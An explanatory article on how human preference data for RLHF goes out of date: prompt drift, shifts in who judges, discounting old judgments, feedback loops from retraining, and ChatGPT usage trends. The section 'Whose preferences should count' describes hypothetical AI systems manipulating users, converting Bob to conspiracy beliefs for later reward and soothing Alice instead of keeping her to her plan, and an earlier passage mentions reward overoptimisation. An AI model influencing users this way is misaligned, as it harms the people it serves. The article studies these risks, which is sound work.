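# Keeping human feedback current: collecting training data from users who change

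## How people's judgments train a model, and what can go out of date

Human feedback is any human judgment of an AI language model's output that developers use to change the model, such as a choice between two answers, a rating, a correction or a reaction. Developers rely on it because nobody has yet defined a good answer in a form that a computer can optimise. People can usually recognise the better of two answers, even if they could not write it themselves or define "better". The standard family of methods for training models on these judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

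A person judges an answer with the tastes and tools they have at the time, and developers then apply that judgment to users who arrive later. How much the delay matters depends on what has changed in between.

### One judgment, from click to model

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, gives two answers to a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One is that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". If a rater picks the scattering answer, the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Many such records make up *preference data*.

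The records then train a *reward model*: typically a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, a score for the answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two.

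Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model gave the scattering answer only a 27% chance and the rater chose it, the correction is large. If the model gave it a 73% chance, the correction is small. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

The rater takes no part in the next stage. The main model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the main model towards answers that score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The reward model learned from 33,000 prompts.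 The final stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. A penalty kept the model near its starting point, because training too hard on an imperfect score raises the score while real quality falls (*overoptimisation*).

So the judgments of a few dozen people stood in for everyone's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the outcome as alignment to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so anyone looking for drift has to distinguish it from that much ordinary disagreement.

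The recipe is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, trains a reward model on pairwise human preferences with the same formula. But human judges now share the work with AI judges. Anthropic used both in post-training Claude Opus 4.5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the model's documentation. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

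### Who supplies the judgments

Most of what outsiders know concerns paid raters. Developers hire them through specialist vendors, and Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000 for six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch each week, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early data. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer who decides mid-project that later data would be better often can't simply postpone.

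Users supply judgments too. *Explicit feedback* is a judgment a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers side by side. *Implicit feedback* is a judgment the developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing the request, or leaving. Some feedback is hard to classify. Someone who picks one of several pictures from an image generator mostly wants the picture, but the developer can record the pick as a preference.

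A company can collect feedback without training on it. In 2025 OpenAI described small trials of candidate models in which it looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It said that all three helped to evaluate a model, and that the thumbs data also became an additional reward signal in training.

### What a dataset contains at a given date

The contents of a preference dataset from date $t$ can be written as a product:

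$$\underbrace{\rho_t(x)}_{\text{prompts}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\pi_t(y' \mid x)}_{\text{answers}} \;\times\; \underbrace{P_t(y \succ y' \mid x)}_{\text{judgments}}$$

At time $t$, $\rho_t(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ arrives, $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model responds with answer $y$, and $P_t$ is the probability that a person drawn at random from those present prefers $y$ to $y'$. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) sets up the learning problem with the same quantities but without the time index. We index them by time because each can change while the others stay the same.

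*Prompt drift* is a change in $\rho_t$, for example when users who once asked for poems start asking for help with a spreadsheet. The old judgments may all still be correct, but they are about requests that have become rare.

The answers change because developers keep changing the model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the usual response. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model, in weekly batches totaling more than a million comparisons. As the chat model improved, the reward model had to score different kinds of answers. The report warns that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" in these conditions, so the team gathered new comparisons on the latest version before each round of tuning. The report doesn't give a measured rate of decay. Feedback on answers from the current version of the model in training is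 called *on-policy data* ("policy" is the reinforcement learning word for the model that acts). Lambert notes that practitioners also use the term loosely for data from the current family of models, and that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

The judgments factor hides two different things. Split the people into groups $g$, each making up a share $w_{g,t}$ of those who judge:

$$P_t(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_g w_{g,t}\, P_{g,t}(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

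*Population change* alters the shares $w$, while *preference drift* alters the $P_g$ terms, meaning that the same people now prefer a different answer to the same request. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe that standard training methods assume preferences stay fixed, though they might change because of new information, social influence, cultural trends or a change in the demographics of the people asked. Under the definitions here, that last item is population change, and the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences depend on framing and drift during labelling as well as after it, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

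Raters' tools can also affect the choices they record. These tools include the interface, the written instructions and, these days, perhaps a chatbot. If a rater starts letting a chatbot choose, the recorded choices may change even though the rater's tastes have not. In the formula this looks like a change in $P_t$, and we can't distinguish it from a real change of mind using the stored comparison alone.

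These changes often arrive together, since new users bring new requests, so a study has to be designed to separate them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of a million timestamped real requests to OpenAI models. One comparison trains a model on earlier prompts and tests it on later ones. Another isolates the effect of unfamiliar users by training on one group, such as light users from the collection's early period, and testing on a different group.

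### A reversal in which nobody changes their mind

Suppose a chatbot's users choose between a terse answer and a long one. Among programmers, 70% prefer the terse answer. Among everyone else, 30% do. At launch programmers make up 80% of the users, so the terse answer wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

of comparisons. Later the product spreads and programmers fall to 30% of users:

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

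The share of users who prefer terse answers has fallen from 62% to 42%, reversing the majority preference, even though no one has changed their mind. In Bradley–Terry terms, the terse answer's lead has gone from about +0.49 to −0.32. A reward model from the launch period would keep rewarding terse answers, against the wishes of most current users.

Now suppose the programmers had stayed at 80%, but the share of them who like terse answers had dropped from 70% to 45%. The total would again be 42%. A developer can't tell from the total which change happened, but the right response depends on it. If the mix of users changed, a developer who knows which users are programmers can keep using the programmers' old judgments and needs new ones only for groups that the old data barely covered. If the programmers' preferences changed, their old judgments are out of date.

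The example also shows a weakness of using a single score for everyone. $r(x,y)$ doesn't account for who is asking, except where the prompt reveals it, and that is why population change does harm in this example. A chatbot that answered programmers tersely and everyone else at length would match the preferred style 70% of the time both at launch and later, whatever the mix of users.

Even a change of a few percentage points in who is judging can completely change a model's behaviour, because a model that maximises the learned reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers and three types of people, in almost equal numbers, whose preferences form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. The model always gives the first answer if one type is very slightly rarer than the others, and always gives the second if that type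 is very slightly more common. The example has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and real preferences may seldom be so close to a tie.

### Why more data of the same age does not help

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, but it doesn't make old data represent current users. With 1,000 comparisons from the launch period, a developer can estimate the terse answer's win rate as 62%, give or take 3 points. With 100,000 from the same period, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate stays near 62% while the rate among current users is 42%.

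Preference labels are usually treated as noisy samples from one stable target. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that independent deviations centred on that target average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater works independently. They hypothesize that stress shifts raters' choices and propose to test this, but the statistical argument holds for any lasting shift.

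Pooling old and new data without regard to date can hide a change in preferences. In an equal mix of launch-period and current comparisons, the terse answer wins 52% of the time, which makes people look almost indifferent even though one clear majority has replaced another. Son and colleagues describe the same effect in training methods that ignore time, which treat change as label noise and give old comparisons as much weight as new ones. Giving old comparisons less weight is an obvious fix, but the right discount rate depends on how fast preferences change.

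Collecting more of the same data also fails to make up for changes in the model, but for a different reason. A million more comparisons between last year's answers would give no direct evidence about kinds of answer that only this year's model writes. Munos and colleagues show that even with infinite data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which model wrote the answers. Like a chess player's rating, each answer's score depends on which others it was compared with. This dependence would vanish if the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly and the data covered all the answers in question, but the formula generally fails when the data combines judgments from groups with different tastes.

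Old data can still be useful; its age is a problem when something relevant has changed since it was collected. *Llama 2* reports no harm from mixing older public datasets into its reward model's training. One version of the model, trained only on answers from its immediate predecessor, got worse at writing rhymes, and the team then brought back the best answers from earlier rounds.

The right remedy depends on what has changed, which is hard to determine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prescribes calibration tasks and periodic audits when annotators' labels change over time, and repeated data collection and adversarial prompts when the model starts to produce unusual outputs. Existing datasets seldom show which change caused a problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds that several public preference datasets differ in their prompts, the sources of their answers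 and their labelling methods all at once, so a reward model's drop in accuracy from one to another has no single identifiable cause. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) comes closer to isolating the cause by changing one factor at a time. One test keeps the same labellers but switches from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. A separate test keeps the source of the prompts but changes the model that writes the answers.

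Evidence on how feedback goes out of date comes from six kinds of work, which differ in how much they can hold constant. Mathematical models isolate a single change exactly, but under assumptions the researchers chose. Usage records show real changes in users and their requests, but usually not which answers those users would have preferred. Training experiments compare models trained on older and newer data, and studies of raters cover the people and tools that produce the labels. Live products have real users, but their habits, their requests and the chatbot all change at the same time. Simulations can run many rounds of feedback in an afternoon, but they replace the users with programs.

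## Mathematical models of ageing preferences and repeated retraining

A developer with old preference data needs to know how far to trust it, and whether collecting more and retraining will eventually make the model match its users' preferences. Theorists have mostly studied the two questions separately. When preferences change for outside reasons, the problem is how to weight old judgments against new ones. But the model itself can also change what people do or want, and then each retraining alters the behaviour or preferences that the next one has to fit.

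### Discounting judgments by age

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score for all time. The *Dynamic Bradley–Terry model* lets the score depend on the date $t$ of the judgment:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\big)$$

The developer wants the scores for the present time $T$, but every choice on file is older than that. The method of Son and colleagues, *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO), gives older choices less weight. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO computes a score from the model itself:

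$$\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's score is high if the model $\pi$ has become more likely to write it than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how closely training holds the two models together. NS-DPO then minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i) - \hat r(x_i,y_i')\big)$$

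where $y_i$ is the answer the person chose and $y_i'$ the one they rejected. The logarithm is DPO's usual penalty for giving a recorded choice a low probability. The new part is the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A choice from the latest period counts in full, one from the period before counts $\gamma$, and one from $k$ periods before counts $\gamma^k$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

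The theory doesn't say why preferences move. It only limits how far. If $\theta^*_t$ stands for the parameters of the best model at time $t$, the total movement must stay within a known budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert \le B_T$$

Preferences can change gradually or suddenly, as long as the total change stays within the budget $B_T$. For a simplified class of models, whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ fixed features, Son and colleagues set $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so faster drift means a steeper discount. They prove that the trained model's shortfall in expected reward is then at most of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The usual rate when preferences don't change is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data when preferences are fixed and sixteen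 times as much when they drift, if $B_T$ stays the same.

The budget $B_T$ may well not stay constant. If preferences change at a steady rate, it grows with the amount of data, and the bound stops shrinking.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using artificial drift. In one dataset, the labels shifted gradually over 100 time steps from US opinion on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO picked the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for methods that ignore dates. In other tests, the labels came from one automatic scorer up to a certain step and from another afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage was up to 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO. Writing the date into the prompt made no meaningful difference.

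These results show that discounting works on the kind of drift it was designed for, but none of the tests included a real person changing their mind, and the requests came from a fixed distribution. In one set of runs, the researchers calculated the discount from the step at which the switch happened, which a developer wouldn't know. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 at step 81. The exact value may not matter much, since in a small synthetic test accuracy stayed above 80% for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97.

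### What freshness costs

With a discount of 0.95 a month, a year-old judgment keeps $0.95^{12} = 54\%$ of its weight. If a developer collects a batch of the same size every month, the total weight is $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots$, which never exceeds $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ batches. Favouring recent judgments therefore limits the effective sample size, however many years the collection goes on.

As an example of this trade-off, suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons a month for five years to estimate how often users prefer a terse answer to a long one. The true rate drifts by half a percentage point a month. A weighted average of the batches lags behind the true rate by the average age of the data times the monthly drift. It also has a random error, given here as a 95% margin.

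| Discount per month | Weight of a year-old judgment | Total weight, in batches | Lag behind current users | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 60 | 14.8 points | ±0.4 points |
| 0.95 | 54% | 19.1 | 8.1 points | ±0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 7% | 5.0 | 2.0 points | ±1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 2.0 | 0.5 points | ±1.8 points |

Random error grows more slowly than the total weight falls, because a down-weighted judgment adds less noise as well as less information. At these volumes, a steep discount is clearly worthwhile. With 100 comparisons a month, the random errors are about three times as large, and 0.8 is a better choice than 0.5. The right discount therefore depends on both how much data arrives and how fast people change.

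Applying a single discount to all judgments is also crude, because judgments about slang may age within months, while those about whether a sum is correct hardly age.

### When the model moves the data

NS-DPO treats drift as independent of the model's release. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that the release itself causes. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

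Write $\theta$ for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, the *induced distribution*. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the error of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$. There are then two different ideas of a good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

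A *stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own release would produce. Neither property implies the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only that model's data, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data it would produce.

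Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is about 83%. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. If the forecasts were about people, a developer who minimised this error would be rewarded for making them more predictable.

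Ordinary retraining looks for the stable point. The developer fits a model, releases it, collects the data that results, and fits again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the settings. Changing the settings by one unit shifts the induced distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how much probability must move and how far. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\mu$ is the loss's minimum upward curvature (its *strong convexity*). Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\mu$.

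An example with squared error, adapted from one of their proofs, shows both outcomes. Let $\theta$ be how detailed a chatbot's answers are, and suppose that users' average taste is $1 + e\theta$, so that they partly come to like what they get. The setting with the smallest squared error is the average taste, so each retraining matches the last average:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 1 + e\,\theta$$

For squared error $\mu = \beta$, so retraining converges only if $e < 1$. If the model starts at 0 and $e = 0.5$, its settings after each retraining are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 2 each time. With $e = 1.2$ they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, and they diverge. A stable point still exists at −5, but each retraining moves the model 20% further from it. When $e = 1$ there is no stable point.

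Meeting the condition guarantees that retraining settles, though some systems that don't meet it also settle. The guarantee no longer holds if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, users want 0 whenever the setting is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can oscillate however weakly the data responds to the setting.

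*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a tradeoff in how often a developer releases updates when data arrives continuously. Never releasing an update avoids disturbing the data but gives up the chance of reaching a stable point, while releasing too eagerly can shift the data so much that convergence suffers.

Old data can help retraining reach a stable point, a benefit that discounting would lose. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the chatbot example, suppose users tire of whatever the chatbot does a lot of, so that $e = -1.2$. Matching the latest average gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, with ever wider swings. Matching the average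 of the last two rounds gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, which settles near 0.45. In the runaway case of $e = 1.2$, averaging only slows the divergence.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a more recent and apparently stronger result, that a broad family of learning methods converges to stability however the data responds to the model. The methods need only *sublinear regret*, which means that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed setting in hindsight. But no single setting is stable in the case that alternates between 0 and 1, so convergence here presumably means something looser, such as stability on average over a series of models.

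### Training on the outputs that users pick

In these models the chatbot influences the training data, but training on human feedback often uses the chatbot's own answers as the data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that trains on the outputs its users like and select, while its outputs gradually change what users like.

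In each round, the model produces $K$ candidates and a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r}$, where $r$ measures how well the candidate's features match the user's current preferences and $\tau$ measures how strongly users favour better matches. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The next model exactly reproduces a mixture of picked outputs (a share $\eta$) and fixed reference data from outside the loop (the rest). Preferences then move slightly towards the new model's average output. A single set of preferences represents all users.

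If the model trains only on picked outputs ($\eta = 1$), it can end up producing a single type of output, which users have come to prefer. Any type can become the only one left, depending on the starting conditions. Wei and colleagues summarize this as any item with even a slight advantage eventually dominating, but their convergence theorem requires much more. For types with no features in common, it applies only if the eventual winner already makes up more than 87.5% of outputs and users' preferences already nearly match it.

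With enough reference data there is a single end state, and every starting point leads to it. The sufficient condition is

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $L_p$ and $L_w$ limit how strongly the selection step reacts to changes in the model and in preferences. These constants are enormous. For gentle choices, with $\tau = 1$, picked outputs may make up at most 0.28% of the training data. For $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion.

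The experiments used far larger shares, from 10% up, so they test the general pattern rather than the theorem's conditions. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on ten classes of picture, using a formula to simulate users' choices. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the generator trained only on the images they picked, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. With an initial preference for cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. When 90% of each training batch was balanced real data, the output stayed close to an even mix from either starting preference. A small language model trained on a selection of its own news texts also narrowed, with sport exceeding 90% of its output after ten rounds. With weaker selection ($\tau = 1$), the image generator stayed close to balanced even without reference data.

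So lock-in seems to happen from much weaker starting positions than the theorem covers. Repeated selection causes most of the lock-in in these runs, and it is less clear how much co-evolving preferences contribute. In the main runs, preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the starting preferences still had 82% of their weight after 20 rounds. At a rate of 30%, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the balanced early output first pulled preferences towards neutrality.

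The most practical result for a developer is that less outside data was needed when it was concentrated on the classes at risk. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8% of the output. Reference data spread evenly over all ten classes failed when it made up half of the training mix and succeeded at 80%. Reference data concentrated mainly on the four classes at risk succeeded at 33%, and cost about two-thirds as much to collect as the evenly spread data that worked.

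### Whose preferences should count

In the example of the detailed chatbot with $e = 0.5$, users who would have wanted a setting of 1 from a chatbot set at 0 end up wanting 2 and getting it, so the error is zero. Whether retraining has served them depends on which of these two preferences counts, which the convergence theory does not determine.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model of this question, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a state $h_t$, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action $a_t$, which can change both states. The reward $R_h(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ depends on the state $h$ from which the person evaluates the action, so the same action can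 be good according to one state and bad according to another. If no way for the AI to behave is best according to every state the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

In their example, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob never wants to see this content now, but he would always want to see it after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

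One natural objective counts each moment as the person evaluates it at that moment:

$$\sum_t R_{h_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward* and argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to it. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy content, because he still objects, and earns 100 each time after that. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

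Using $R_{h_0}$ throughout holds the person's original preferences fixed, which removes that particular incentive but locks those preferences in. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it can have the same effect. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his judgments, the best policy under $R_{h_0}$ is to keep him one. A therapy chatbot that learned from a client's early judgments would go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client might otherwise have come to question.

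Counting only the person's final verdict has a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food in future. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to keep her to the plan. She ends up content, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start. A developer could instead privilege one state of the person, such as the present one, and Son and colleagues place NS-DPO partly in that category. But someone then has to choose the state, and the formal structure may not help, because Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation they represent. If the content that Bob at first dislikes were physiotherapy exercises, most people would want the system to persist.

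They compared eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only where it is unambiguously desirable. Each objective either allowed some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

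This complicates the case for fresh feedback. A developer who collects judgments once leans towards users' original preferences and risks locking them in, while one who keeps collecting leans towards real-time reward and accepts whatever users have become, including through the model's influence. Planning over a shorter horizon, for example by training each answer only for its immediate rating, weakens the incentive to change people for later reward, though Carroll and colleagues find that it can create other incentives to influence them. It also doesn't stop the drift in the chatbot example, where nobody plans ahead.

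### Where language models break the assumptions

Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its internal parameters, since users see only the predictions. Even then, the Bradley–Terry loss isn't strongly convex in the scores, because it flattens out as the gap between two answers' scores grows.

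The amount of data required is a further obstacle. When Perdomo and colleagues replace perfect knowledge of $D(\theta)$ with samples, the number of samples their theorem requires each round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is very high for text.

Users also remember earlier models, but in the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people respond to each model as if it were the first ever released. The theory also requires a model to produce the same data whenever it is released, which excludes the outside drift that NS-DPO was built to handle. NS-DPO leaves out the model's influence, though a chatbot with millions of users presumably faces both that influence and outside drift.

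The most serious problem may be the one in Munos and colleagues' three-answer example, where a slight change in who judges flips the model's behaviour. That example had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a weak penalty still leaves a lot of amplification. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by

$$e^{(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))/\lambda}$$

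In the earlier example, the terse answer's lead falls from +0.49 to −0.32. If the starting model writes terse and long answers equally often, then with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in Son and colleagues' language-model tests, the ideal model goes from 99% terse answers to 4%. With $\lambda = 1$ it would go from 62% to 42%, matching the change in users' preferences.

The amplification can undo convergence even when users are only slightly suggestible. Suppose terse answers win 40% of comparisons when the chatbot never writes them and 60% when it always does, with the lead changing evenly in between. Each round, the developer learns the current scores perfectly and retrains from the same starting model with $\lambda = 0.1$. A chatbot that begins with 51% terse answers passes 90% after six rounds and levels off near 98%, while one that begins at 49% ends near 2%. If users react the other way,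 tiring of whichever style they see more of, the chatbot ends up alternating between about 98% and 2% terse at every retraining. With $\lambda = 1$, it would settle at an even split whichever way users react.

This toy example has two answers and assumes perfect optimisation, but real training usually stops well short of the optimum. The behaviour of repeated reward-model training therefore has to be measured. A developer can't infer from users' mild reactions that the loop will converge, because convergence depends on how strongly users respond to the model multiplied by how strongly training responds to their feedback.

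## Usage records: who uses chatbots and how their requests change

Companies' logs of real conversations provide part of what developers need to measure how fast feedback ages. The logs record what people ask for and when, so they are mainly evidence about prompt drift. Researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft found that requests change within months, but they disagree about where the change comes from.

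Write $v_{i,t}$ for the share of all messages that user $i$ sends at time $t$, and $\rho_{i,t}(x)$ for the probability that one of that user's messages is request $x$. The overall mix of requests is then

$$\rho_t(x) = \sum_i v_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}(x)$$

The mix of requests can change because people ask for different things ($\rho_{i,t}$), because some existing users start sending more messages than others ($v_{i,t}$), or because new users arrive. Each cause calls for a different sample of new prompts.

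### ChatGPT: change within every sign-up group

By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied its consumer plans from inside OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They excluded deleted conversations and users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The last exclusion makes the sample resemble the conversations OpenAI could train on.

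No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without context. In the instructions' examples, "rewrite this HR complaint" counted as paid work and "does ice reduce pimples?" did not. The team checked the labels against human judgments on conversations from WildChat.

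The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. A developer still using a representative set of June 2024 prompts in June 2025 would have given work requests 47% of the weight when they made up 27% of traffic.

The topics of requests also changed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help dropped from 12% to around 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed near 29%. Some of the change resulted directly from product updates. When ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, requests involving images and other media spiked in April,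 then settled at just over 7%, up from 2% in summer 2024.

ChatGPT's users were changing too. Chatterji and colleagues matched the first names of about 1.1 million users against public lists and set aside names they couldn't classify. The share of active users with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months after the launch in late 2022 to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, reports that use grew more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

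Chatterji and colleagues divided users by the quarter in which they signed up and found that the share of non-work messages rose within every group. Later groups started with a somewhat higher share, but the earliest group's share stayed very close to the share for all users. The researchers conclude that most of the shift away from work came from existing groups rather than new users.

The data on names is also evidence against explaining the change in requests simply by the arrival of new users. Users with feminine names were relatively likely to ask for help with writing, and users with masculine names to look for information. The growing share of users with feminine names should therefore, by itself, have raised the share of requests for writing help and lowered the share for information, but the opposite happened.

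However, a sign-up group's mix of requests can change even if each member keeps asking for the same kinds of things. Suppose a group has two members who each send ten messages a day, one only about work and the other never about work. If the second starts sending 27 a day, the group's non-work share rises from 50% to 73%. Messages per user did rise in every sign-up group. People may also have moved their work to company accounts or coding tools, which the sample excludes. The results by sign-up group are good evidence that newcomers weren't the main cause of the change, but they don't establish that a typical user's interests changed.

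### What the 2026 figures add

OpenAI now publishes Signals, a regular series on ChatGPT use, which it describes as aggregated statistics with a little random noise added to protect individuals (OpenAI, 2026). The latest release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), covers July 2024 to September 2026 and again leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), 32.2% of messages in September 2026 were about work. About 68% were not, compared with 73% in June 2025, so the rapid move towards private use evidently didn't continue. It is harder to say whether it reversed, because the 2025 paper and Signals don't match where they overlap, even though both use the same classification instructions. Between July 2024 and June 2025, information-seeking rose by ten percentage points in the 2025 paper but by only 1.6 points in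 Signals, from 16.7% to 18.3%.

The sampling differs, though. Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation, so a quick question counts as much as an afternoon of editing, and averaged over 28 days. Signals samples a million messages a month. OpenAI also revised the figures for earlier months in the latest release, and Search Engine Journal could not find a stated reason. Whatever the cause, a developer using the paper would estimate about six times as much drift in this category as one using Signals. The decline in writing is better supported because it appears in both series. In Signals, writing fell from 34.1% in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026.

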